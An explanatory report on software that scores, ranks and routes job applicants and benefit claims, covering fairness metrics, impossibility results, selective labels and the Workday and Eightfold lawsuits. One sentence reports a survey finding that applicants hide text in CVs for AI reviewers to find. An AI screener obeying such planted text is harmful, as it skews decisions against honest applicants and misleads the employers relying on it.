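# Automated ranking, scoring and routing of job applicants, citizens and benefit cases, and who is accountable for the outcome

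## What these systems do and where they are used

Employers and public bodies use software to sort job applications, benefit claims and requests for help before staff read them. The software gives each case a number or a label, which the institution uses to decide who gets attention first, who gets checked and who hears nothing more. Some tools are simple, such as an online form that turns away anyone without a driving licence, while others are models trained on millions of records. When the outcome is wrong, the company that built the tool, the institution that runs it and the employee who signed the decision can each blame one of the others.

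### An applicant, a claimant and a person who needs housing

A job application may begin with a set of online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about four million applications that went through one such system, made by the company pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model uses the results to give each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The system recommends applicants who score above 0.5 and does not recommend those who score below it. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and on average the system did not recommend 41.8% of them. Bommasani and colleagues treat those as rejections because no hiring team could review that many applications by hand. An applicant who scores just below 0.5 is therefore probably rejected without anyone reading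 the application.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps select claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for a check called a Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. If the model flags a claim and officials take it up, a member of staff examines it and decides whether anything changes. Otherwise, payments continue. In a written answer of 22 October, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP told MPs that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The trial is compatible with that statement because a review is a check on accuracy, and a member of staff examines the claim before any investigation.

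A local authority with more requests for housing than homes may rank them by a score of need. Caseworkers then open the highest-scoring files first and may take months to reach the rest. Other software flags people who may need help before they ask for it. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, describes one such tool in *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries*. The tool, used in the English borough of Maidstone, pools records from several agencies and alerts officers to events such as a missed utility payment. It does not flag residents whose difficulties do not appear in those records.

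Human attention helps job applicants and people seeking housing but is usually unwelcome to benefit claimants, so the same kind of mistake harms these groups in different ways.

### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or label that a system gives a case to estimate something about it | An application gets 0.48 for fit with the job |
| Ranking | The order of cases by score, which decides who comes first | The housing office opens the file with the highest need score |
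| Threshold | The score at which the institution treats a case differently | Applications below 0.5 get "do not recommend" |
| Routing | Sending a case down one path rather than another | A simple claim goes to automatic payment, a doubtful one to a caseworker |
| Target | The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, which may differ from what the institution cares about | A model learns who resembles current staff, while the employer wants people who will do the job well |
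| Proxy | A recorded feature that stands in for another | A gap in employment may track illness |
| Base rate | The share of all cases that truly have the property in question | 30 of every 1,000 claims contain an overpayment, or 3% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that truly have it | Staff check 100 flagged claims and find 20 overpayments, or 20% |
| False positive | A case that the system flags wrongly | A correct claim goes to review |
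| False negative | A case that the system should have flagged and did not | An overpaid claim passes unchecked |
| Override | A reviewer's decision to depart from the output | A recruiter interviews someone marked "do not recommend" |
| Ratification | Human sign-off that adds no independent judgment | A caseworker approves every proposed refusal without opening the file |

The target a model is trained to predict deserves the most suspicion, because it is a choice that can be mistaken for a fact. To build a model for a client, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role with random profiles from its database. The score therefore estimates how closely an applicant resembles current employees. Bommasani and colleagues did not set out to measure whether this resemblance predicts good work. In the critical essay *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*,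 O'Sullivan (2026) argues that where the current workforce is homogeneous, such a model will mark down anyone with an unusual background. O'Sullivan sees a similar flaw in fraud models, which learn from records of whom investigators chose to look at in the past.

According to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited by IBTimes UK, 21% of Universal Credit reviews find a payment error, so roughly four in five of the people reviewed had done nothing that needed correcting. That figure is the precision of the review programme, not of the model on trial, which should raise it if it works. How much imprecision is tolerable depends on what happens after a case is flagged. In domestic abuse cases, the OECD paper notes, a false alarm matters less when police use the prediction to decide which call to answer first than when it triggers something more severe. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces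 false positives but increases false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both unless the model separates the cases perfectly.

### Rules, trained models and language models

With a hand-written rule, a person specifies what the system does in a given case, such as rejecting an application if the candidate has no work permit, or sending a claim to a caseworker if the stated rent is above a certain sum. These rules can be harsh or mistaken, but people can read them and can usually find out who wrote them.

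To build a statistical model, staff choose a set of past cases and a target outcome, and the software works out which combinations of features went with that outcome, so nobody writes the condition by hand. Canada's employment ministry used such a model after the pandemic, when emergency benefits had left a backlog of employment-insurance claims. According to the OECD, the model predicted the most probable outcome of each recalculation and sorted the work accordingly, so that officers had fewer old claims to review. Such models are typically consistent in the narrow sense that the same inputs produce the same score. This allowed Bommasani and colleagues to calculate what every applicant in their data would have scored for every job.

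Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process a CV, a cover letter or a caseworker's notes without anyone turning the text into columns of data, and an employer can write the criteria in ordinary sentences. But the output can change with the wording of the instruction, and the document being assessed can itself contain instructions. In a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, reported in TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, 25% of employers in the UK and Ireland said they had seen applicants hide text in CVs for AI reviewers to find.

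Governments have so far used generative AI, which includes language models, mostly for lower-risk work. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 20 of 36 member countries use it to support civil servants with tasks such as drafting and search, and 15 use it for reports or summaries that inform decisions. The summaries may matter more than the label "lower-risk" suggests, because a caseworker who reads a summary instead of the file sees only what the model included.

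Real systems often mix these types. For example, Korea's workers' compensation service selects injured workers for rehabilitation by combining rule-based filtering with comparison to past cases. Explaining a single result from such a system requires finding out which part produced it.

### The parties

The person scored supplies the data, sometimes without knowing that a score exists. The reviewer is the recruiter or caseworker who sees the output and accepts or overrides it. The deployer is the employer or public body that uses the system, and it normally sets the threshold and decides what happens above and below it. The vendor builds or sells the product. A legislator or senior manager set the policy that the system serves.

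These roles overlap in practice. At pymetrics the vendor designed the games and trained the models, but each employer chose which of its staff would serve as examples. Employers also used the recommendations differently. Some had the "recommend" group split in two, which gave a red, yellow and green display, and others used five tiers. The DWP developed its own model for child-maintenance cases, so it is both vendor and deployer. Vendors tend to describe their part as small. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software that faces a discrimination suit in California, says in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control" of the process, which the plaintiffs dispute.

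Policymakers are easy to overlook, but their rules influence how states use these systems. Under the Trump administration's rules for SNAP, the US food-stamp programme, states face financial penalties if they make too many payment errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are now spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out. The penalties, set by policymakers rather than vendors or caseworkers, give states a strong reason to worry about errors that cost them money, and perhaps less reason to worry about families who wait longer for food.

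### Why institutions adopt them

Employers mostly give the volume of applications as their reason for automating. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that automated screening lets them process large pools of applicants faster, and FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing* reports that recruiters turn to it because they have many candidates and limited resources. Greenhouse's chief executive says in TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* that five applications in 100 reach an interview. He sells software for the purpose, but the pymetrics figure of 2,404 applications per position also indicates high volume. Candidates' own use of AI probably accounts for some of this volume, because applications that take less effort to write are easier to send in bulk. In a survey by the recruitment-software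 company ICIMS (2026) and Aptitude Research, 74% of companies said that candidates now use AI in their job search.

Cost is another common reason for using these systems. Half of the organisations in the ICIMS survey named efficiency as their main goal, while 28% named better decisions. In government, eolas Magazine quotes an OECD finding that 57% of 200 AI use cases aimed to automate, streamline or tailor services. The DWP's child-maintenance model identifies arrangements at risk of breaking down. The department estimates that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time employees. These are the department's own figures, reported in *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, a release from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

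Critics sometimes understate the case for using these systems to make decisions more consistent. Before Korea's compensation service adopted its system, the quality of a rehabilitation plan depended on the manager's experience. In the UK, researchers compared a machine-learning model with the questionnaire that police used to predict repeat domestic violence. The OECD reports that the share of cases wrongly predicted to be free of violence was 6.3% with the model and 11.5% with the questionnaire. The comparison assumes that over-detecting violence is better than under-detecting it, and the researchers wanted a more sensitive tool to deal with the false positives.

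Institutions also adopt scoring because they distrust human judgment, with some reason. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found discrimination in decisions on résumés with racialised names. The Dutch government presented its system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective risk scoring, according to O'Sullivan, but the result was wrongful accusations against tens of thousands of families. Neither example shows whether people or software are more biased, because that requires measuring both on the same kind of case. Only 10 of 36 countries in the OECD survey report measuring what their government AI achieves at all.

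### How widely institutions use them

Estimates of how many organisations use AI in hiring range from about a quarter to more than nine in ten, largely because surveys cover different people and different uses. The best US figures from outside the software industry come from SHRM, the professional body for human-resources staff, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% said their organisation used AI in HR and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another and did not weight the answers, so the results are not precise enough to report decimals. The 27% also includes uses that don't involve judging applicants, such as writing job postings and scheduling interviews, which SHRM lists among the most common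 uses alongside screening and matching résumés.

Vendors report much higher numbers. Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026), from a company that sells interview and assessment software, reports that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily. In the SHRM survey, 55% of HR professionals whose organisations had already adopted AI used it at least weekly. Estimates also vary with how much use a survey requires before counting a company. In the ICIMS survey, 69% of companies use AI somewhere in hiring, and 18% use it broadly. The same survey found that 58% of talent-acquisition leaders were unclear about the difference between AI and automation, which casts doubt on any survey that relies on them to tell the two apart. The figure of more than nine in ten, which Bommasani and colleagues take from earlier research, covers US employers that use "hiring algorithms" to screen or rank applicants,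 a term broad enough to include hand-written filters.

Two 2026 surveys of hiring managers, both by companies that help people write CVs, disagree on how common it is for AI to reject applicants before a person sees them. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that in the Resume Genius survey, 6% said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said it screens some out under rules set by humans. The same outlet's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that in the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% said AI automatically rejects applicants before human review. Question wording may explain part of the gap, and neither survey's figures are safe to quote alone.

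In 2025, 20.0% of European enterprises used AI for any purpose, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. A claim that three-quarters of employers use AI in hiring therefore cannot be true of European firms in general, though it may be true of big ones.

The OECD survey is the broadest count of AI use in public administration. In the 2025 edition, 27 of 36 countries (75%) used AI in public services, up from 22 of 33 two years earlier, and 31 of 36 used it in internal processes. The United States and Germany did not take part. The survey counts a country if it reports any such use, so an information chatbot counts the same as a model that scores every benefit claim. In social protection, an EU observatory had identified 58 AI uses by national governments, 40 at local level and 17 at regional level by May 2025. The OECD paper describes most current use in the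 field as client support, back-office automation and the detection of error and fraud, and says the use of prediction to offer help early is still limited. How many people these systems score each year is unknown, and in most countries an outsider would struggle to find out, because only six of the 36 governments keep an open register of the algorithms they use.

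## How a score becomes a queue

When an institution has more cases than its staff can review, it needs a rule for turning scores into a list of cases for them. That rule can affect people as much as the model does.

### Scoring, sorting and cutting

The software scores every case and sorts them from highest to lowest. The institution then either fixes a number of cases, *k*, and sends the top *k* to staff, or fixes a threshold and sends everything above it. Pymetrics used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the number of recommended applicants depended on who applied. With a top-*k* rule, the workload stays steady and the threshold moves. If staff review 2,000 cases a month, the threshold is the score of the 2,000th case.

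A top-*k* rule makes each person's treatment depend on who else is in the pool. If claims double in a recession and staff numbers do not, staff may not check a claim that they would have checked a year earlier. When people want to be selected, a top-*k* rule can also permanently exclude some of them. Suppose a housing office receives 100 requests a week, has time for 80 and always takes the highest scores first. The lowest-scoring fifth will wait indefinitely unless the office gives credit for waiting time.

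Sorting cases also requires a more precise score than applying a pass mark does. The cases ranked 2,000th and 2,001st may differ by far less than the model's margin of error, yet staff open only one of them. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US federal employment-discrimination law, and other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). Under these guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may be insufficient to justify ranking people by their results.

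### What 2,000 reviews find

Suppose a benefit department has 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 contain an error, a base rate of 5%. Staff can review 2,000 claims. If they choose at random, they should find about 100 errors. If they review the 2,000 highest-scoring claims instead, and the model's precision among those is 20%, they find 400. They also review 1,600 people whose claims are correct, and 4,600 errors remain among the 98,000 claims that nobody reviews.

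| Method | Errors found | Correct claimants reviewed | Errors unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 100 | 1,900 | 4,900 |
| Model with 20% precision | 400 | 1,600 | 4,600 |
| Perfect model | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Reviewers find four times as many errors when the model selects claims as when claims are chosen at random, and they review 300 fewer people who did nothing wrong. Even with a perfect model, the department would miss 3,000 errors because it has too few reviewers. These counts assume that reviewers judge every claim they open correctly, which they may not.

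Precision is the share of the cases staff open that are true cases. Recall is the share of all true cases that the system flags for staff to open. The false positive rate is the chance that someone with a correct claim gets flagged.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | True positives ÷ all flagged cases | 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20% |
| Recall | True positives ÷ all cases that truly have the property | 400 ÷ 5,000 = 8% |
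| False positive rate | False positives ÷ all cases that lack the property | 1,600 ÷ 95,000 = 1.7% |

Overall accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly, is a poor guide when few claims contain errors. This model labels 93,800 of the 100,000 claims correctly, or 93.8%, but a system that flagged nobody would score 95%. A buyer who hears that a fraud model is "94% accurate" should ask for its precision and recall at the number of cases that staff can review.

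Precision usually falls as reviewers move down the list. Suppose the department doubled its reviewers and the next 2,000 claims contained 300 errors. Recall would rise to 14%, while precision across all 4,000 reviews would fall to 17.5%. To judge whether the extra staff are worth their cost, the department should use the second batch's 15% precision, since the average includes the higher-ranked claims, where errors are more common.

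### Comparing groups in the queue

Suppose people born abroad file 20,000 of the claims and receive 800 of the 2,000 flags. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are selected, here 800 ÷ 20,000, or 4%. The other 80,000 claims receive 1,200 flags, a rate of 1.5%. People born abroad are therefore about 2.7 times as likely to face a review.

In hiring, where being selected is a benefit, the usual comparison is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the EEOC guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. This evidence is the starting point for a disparate-impact inquiry, and the employer can still justify the procedure.

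Suppose a shortlist of 20 people has 5 of 150 older applicants and 15 of 250 younger ones. The selection rates are 3.3% and 6%, so the impact ratio is 0.56, which is below four-fifths. The guidelines that set the four-fifths rule cover race, sex and ethnic group and expressly do not apply to the federal law on age discrimination, so an employer checking this shortlist would be using only their method of calculation.

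With 20 places, chance could also explain much of the gap. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes an employer that hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would draw no conclusion from four hires. They suggest checking whether choosing one different person would put the disadvantaged group ahead. On the shortlist, swapping one younger applicant for an older one raises the ratio only to 0.71, and it takes three swaps to give older applicants the higher rate. Even so, if age made no difference, a result at least this bad for older applicants would occur about one time in six. The same rates across ten such shortlists would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. An employer with a worrying ratio on one small shortlist should therefore collect results from more of them before deciding whether there is a problem.

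The agencies relied on a ratio instead of a test of statistical significance because, in a small sample, even a large real difference often fails such a test. But the ratio depends on which outcome one counts. In the benefit example, 96% of the group and 98.5% of everyone else are not reviewed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold. Dividing the review rates, 1.5% by 4%, gives 0.375, well below it.

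The *Questions & Answers* addresses this problem with an example about arrest records. If a ban on hiring people with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants, the pass rates are 90% and 96%, and the ratio is about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a large national sample and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. In 2023, the EEOC similarly warned that an algorithmic hiring tool could meet the four-fifths rule and still be unlawful, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*.

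The guideline may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. On 16 October the EEOC sent a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its version for White House review (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). The commission projected in its agenda that the rule would take effect in January 2027. Withdrawal would not by itself end disparate-impact claims, because that liability comes from Title VII.

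### Why a score cannot pass every test of fairness

Review rates of 4% and 1.5% do not show whether the department treats the group unfairly, because a higher share of the group's claims might contain errors. Suppose 10% of the group's claims do (2,000 claims), against 3.75% of the rest (3,000 claims), and the model's precision is 20% for both. Staff then find 160 errors in the group and 240 elsewhere, which is a recall of 8% in each case. The model is even-handed by these two measures, since flagged claims are equally likely to contain an error in either group, and incorrect claims are equally likely to be caught.

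People with correct claims are nearly three times as likely to face a review if they belong to the group. In the group, 640 of the 18,000 people with correct claims go through a review (3.6%), compared with 960 of 77,000 outside it (1.2%).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that produces this result. With *b* for a group's base rate, and with the false negative rate rewritten as recall, it reads:

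False positive rate = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same in two groups, the false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. The department could keep precision at 20% and lower that group's false positive rate to match other claimants', but recall in the group would fall from 8% to 2.8%, so staff would find 56 of the group's errors instead of 160.

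Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. An earlier version of the paper (Chouldechova, 2016) gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48% respectively. These figures give a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

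The same conflict exists in the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that are meant as probabilities and set three conditions for them:

- Calibration within groups: of the people who score 0.2, 20% truly have the property, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who truly have the property get the same average score in each group.
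- Balance for the negative class: people who lack it also get the same average score in each group.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

To prove this, let *y* be the average score of people who have the property and *x* the average score of those who lack it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *b*, so *by* + (1 − *b*)*x* = *b*. Rearranging gives *x* = (1 − *y*) × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*). The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) is 0.111 for the group in the benefit example and 0.039 for everyone else, so the equation can hold for both only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction.

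Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can meet all three conditions, even approximately, only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their result holds for any method of scoring, so replacing the software with a panel of caseworkers who estimate risk would not remove the conflict between the conditions.

An institution therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. Chouldechova lists the choices as unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal precision, and suggests that unequal precision may be preferable in some cases. One way to implement that choice is to set a separate threshold for each group. For COMPAS, equalising the false positive rates while holding precision fixed would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

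The right measure and the tolerance for false alarms both depend largely on what a flag leads to. A large gap in false positive rates is hard to defend when a flag leads to a review or a penalty, while recall matters more when a high score leads to help. All these measures also assume that the recorded target is correct, so a health-care model that predicts spending instead of illness could score well on all of them and still overlook sick people.

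The theorem does not excuse every disparity, because some are avoidable. Suppose the base rate were 5% in both groups and the flags were distributed as before. With 20% precision in both groups, staff would catch 16% of the group's errors and 6% of everyone else's, and the false positive rates would be 3.4% and 1.3%. The theorem does not make these differences unavoidable, and the department could correct them. To tell an avoidable disparity from an unavoidable one, the department needs to know each group's true base rate, which its records may not show.

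### When nobody checks the outcome

After its 2,000 reviews, the department knows whether those claims were correct, but not whether the other 98,000 were. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies how to evaluate models in this situation, where past human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released, nor does an employer learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Police records are also incomplete. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did.

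Institutions therefore see their false positives much more clearly than their false negatives. The department can count the 1,600 correct claims it reviewed, but it has no list of the 4,600 errors it missed. It can calculate precision from its own files. To calculate recall, it has to estimate how many errors are in the claims nobody opened.

The gap becomes more serious when the department trains its next model on these records. In the same example, the true base rate is 5% in both groups, and the first model gave the group 800 of the 2,000 flags. Staff found 160 errors in the group's claims and 240 in the others. If the department now treats every unreviewed claim as correct, its training data will show errors in 0.8% of the group's claims and 0.3% of the others. The group appears 2.7 times as error-prone only because staff reviewed a larger share of its claims. The flaw that O'Sullivan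 describes in fraud models can arise this way without anyone intending it.

If the new model allocated reviews in proportion to recorded errors, the group would again get 40% of them, although it has only 20% of the real errors. That would preserve the bias, but sorting claims by score can increase it. A model whose only input was group membership would place all 20,000 of the group's claims ahead of everyone else's, so all 2,000 reviews would go to that group, and the following year's records would contain no errors by anyone else. Real models use many features, so the effect is usually weaker, but a proxy for group membership can push the queue in the same direction.

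The department could leave unreviewed claims out of the training data. That removes the false contrast, because among reviewed claims the error rate is 20% in both groups. But the new model would then learn only from the kinds of claim the old one selected, and a type of error the old model never flagged would still go undetected. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the human decision-makers knew. They propose filling some of the gaps with expert judgment. If experienced staff all treat a kind of case the same way, the model can learn from their decision in place of the missing outcome. This method is only as reliable as the experts, and the model would learn any prejudice they all share as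 if it were fact.

Another method, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, uses differences in strictness between human decision-makers to evaluate a model. It starts with the cases of a lenient judge, who released most defendants, so most outcomes are known. The model then picks further defendants to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and the researchers compare how many of those released by each went on to fail. The comparison is fair only if the judges received similar cases. In a benefit department, the officer who opens the most claims would take the place of the lenient judge. In work on traffic stops, *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* separates whether police searched a driver from what they found. Benefit records similarly need to separate whether anyone checked a claim from whether they found an error, because a claim with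 no recorded error may never have been checked.

These methods are still developing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improves on the rough methods now in use and applies the result to criminal justice. Such methods can extract more from existing records, but they cannot recover much about a kind of case that nobody examined.

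The most direct remedy is to examine some cases at random. If the department reserved 200 of its 2,000 reviews for randomly chosen claims, those reviews would find about 10 errors instead of 40. The department would therefore miss about 30 errors it would otherwise have found, or fewer if the random reviews replaced those of the lowest-ranked flags. It would also put about 190 people with correct claims through a review that nothing about their claims had prompted. But it would get an estimate of the base rate that does not depend on the model. One year's sample would give an imprecise estimate, since chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16 errors. Only about 40 of the claims would come from the smaller group, too few to tell a base rate of 5% from one of 10%, so the department would have to combine several years or sample that group more heavily. An employer can similarly interview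 a few applicants its tool did not recommend, although it would have to hire some of them to find out how they perform in the job.

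## Ranking and screening job applicants

Hiring software can screen out an applicant at any of several stages before a recruiter reads the application. Much of the public detail about commercial tools comes from two US lawsuits, one against Workday and one against Eightfold, which both sell recruitment software. Some of it is the vendors' own description of their products, and the rest is allegation, much of which Workday disputes.

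### Before anyone reads a résumé

Some potential applicants are filtered out before they apply because they are never shown the advert. An employer that advertises on a social network chooses a target audience, and the platform then decides which members see the advert, partly by predicting who will respond. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Discrimination through Optimization* by buying job adverts on Facebook with identical target audiences. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. These figures are too old to describe today's platforms, but they point to a gap in later checks on the employer. An impact ratio compares only people who applied, so it can show no disparity even when few women saw the advert.

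Applicants then meet the knockout questions, which are hand-written rules attached to the application form. In a court brief of March 2025, Workday gave the example of a customer that rejects everyone who says they are unwilling to relocate. The customer can have the software send the rejection email immediately or later. Workday said that this feature involves no AI and only carries out the customer's settings. A badly worded question can reject people by accident. For example, someone who already lives in the right city might answer "no" when asked about moving there.

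These settings make fast rejections hard to interpret. Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff against Workday, applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* (2025). A recruiter is unlikely to have weighed his application in those 55 minutes, but the same email could have come from an AI score, a knockout rule, or a mass rejection, which Workday's customers can send to whole groups of applicants. Workday has also stated that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period covered by the suit. That figure includes rejections by people and by simple rules, so it does not measure what the AI did.

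After applicants pass the knockout questions, software called a parser turns their résumés into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. Workday's HiredScore gives no grade to applicants who send no résumé or use an unsupported file format, as Workday's *Concept* (2023) explains to recruiters. It also gives no grade when the employer has not written a job description. An ungraded applicant has not failed any requirement, but a recruiter who filters the list to show only the top grades will probably never see that person.

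### Workday's labels and grades

Candidate Skills Match is the older of Workday's matching tools. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the description Workday gave in written answers to the plaintiffs. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then determines how much they overlap. It reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as "pending" or "unable to score". Customers can switch it on or off.

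Workday admits all of that but denies that the labels amount to recommendations. It says it does not screen people out or predict how well they would do in a job. Judge Rita Lin was not persuaded at that early stage. She wrote that a person labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, and she left open whether anything less than "strong" would also count. Whether a label below "strong" hurts an applicant may depend on the competition. If 40 people are labelled "strong" and the recruiter has time for only 30, a "good" label helps an applicant no more than a "low" one.

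Spotlight, which Workday acquired with HiredScore in April 2024, uses more than applicants' skills. Its inputs include the locations of the role and the candidate, years of experience, and education level and major, according to a joint letter to the court quoted by PPC Land. Each can matter to a job, but years of experience also correlate with age, and an address can correlate with race. In a complaint amended in March 2026, the plaintiffs also allege that Workday's tools use employment gaps and medical leave as data points, HR Dive (2026) reports. Workday told ITPro that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. Both accounts could be true, because an employment gap can be a proxy for illness.

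Spotlight grades each candidate from A to D. An A means the candidate meets or exceeds the basic requirements, a B that they meet them, a C that they meet some, and a D that they don't meet them. Workday advises recruiters that people with a C or D may still be a great fit. In its example, an employer asks for a master's degree and ten years of experience, but an engineer with a bachelor's degree and eight years suits the job better than applicants who have both. The recruiter finds the engineer only after working through the As and Bs.

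Workday (2026) has since offered customers a version of Spotlight in which a language model checks each qualification against the résumé. An applicant who meets every basic qualification within the tool's scope gets an A or B. A recruiter who opens the profile can see which requirements the model marked as unmet and which part of the résumé it used, which should make mistakes easier to catch. The list of basic qualifications now acts largely as a threshold. A manager who lists "five years' experience" as basic instead of preferred can lower a person with four and a half years to a C. Employers who adopt the new version across the company keep the old one for vacancies that were already open, so two people who apply to the same company on the same day may get grades from different algorithms.

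Fetch, the second HiredScore tool, searches for people to fill a vacancy. HiredScore says it searches people who applied for other jobs at the employer and agreed to further consideration, and PPC Land adds that it also finds current employees. A person Fetch overlooks loses a chance at a job they did not know existed, and there is no rejection to count.

### Rankings that learn from past hiring

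Some tools also use the outcomes of earlier applications. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* describes one that combines keyword matching with a comparison of each candidate's work history to those of past candidates. Employers cannot change the factors, which Dayforce says keeps the evaluation consistent and reduces bias. This prevents a manager from changing them to favour a particular candidate, but it does not correct whatever bias the historical records contain. Amazon abandoned a model of this type in 2017 because it had learned mainly from men's résumés and marked women down.

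Eightfold's match score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Eightfold describes it as a prediction of how well one person fits one job, so an applicant can get a 4 for one vacancy and a 2 for another. The company acknowledges that the scores can produce a ranked list. Its *Responsible AI* says that employers use them mainly in the first phase of external applications. An audit of the model covered more than 29 million assessments from 2024 and 2025, counting only candidates who had declared demographic information.

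Two job applicants sued the company on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, reconstruct the calculation largely from a post by one of Eightfold's engineers:

1. A language model converts the job description and the candidate's profile into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Similar work gets similar numbers even under different titles, such as machine-learning engineer at a fintech company and data scientist at an insurer.
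2. The software calculates features from the two. They include the overlap in skills, the fit of the candidate's past and predicted future job titles, how much the candidate's former employers resemble this one, and how closely the candidate matches the hiring manager and high-performing employees.
3. A further model blends the features into a score. It has learned from tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a job, where the outcome was known.

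The complaint quotes Eightfold marketing that gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of the outcomes in the third step, all of which are employers' decisions. A model trained on these decisions predicts whom recruiters will choose, which is different from what the engineer's phrase for the result, "likelihood of success", suggests. The features in the second step may narrow the field further, because they favor candidates who resemble the hiring manager.

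Other parts of the complaint have less support in Eightfold's descriptions of its product. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that the company collects social media profiles, location data and records of device activity, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before a person looks at them. Neither plaintiff claims to have seen her own score. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal in December 2025 through a web address containing "eightfold.ai/careers" and did not get an interview. She reasonably believes that Eightfold scored her, but her belief is based on that address and the company's public account of how its product works.

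A ranking that learns only from past choices has a further weakness, because it favours the kinds of people the employer already knows about. Li, Raymond and Bergman studied an alternative in *Hiring as Exploration*. They took records of professional-services recruiting at a Fortune 500 company and compared the firm's own choice of whom to interview with the choices of two types of algorithm. A conventional model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of getting the job if interviewed. The alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty:

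Priority = predicted chance of a hire + bonus for uncertainty

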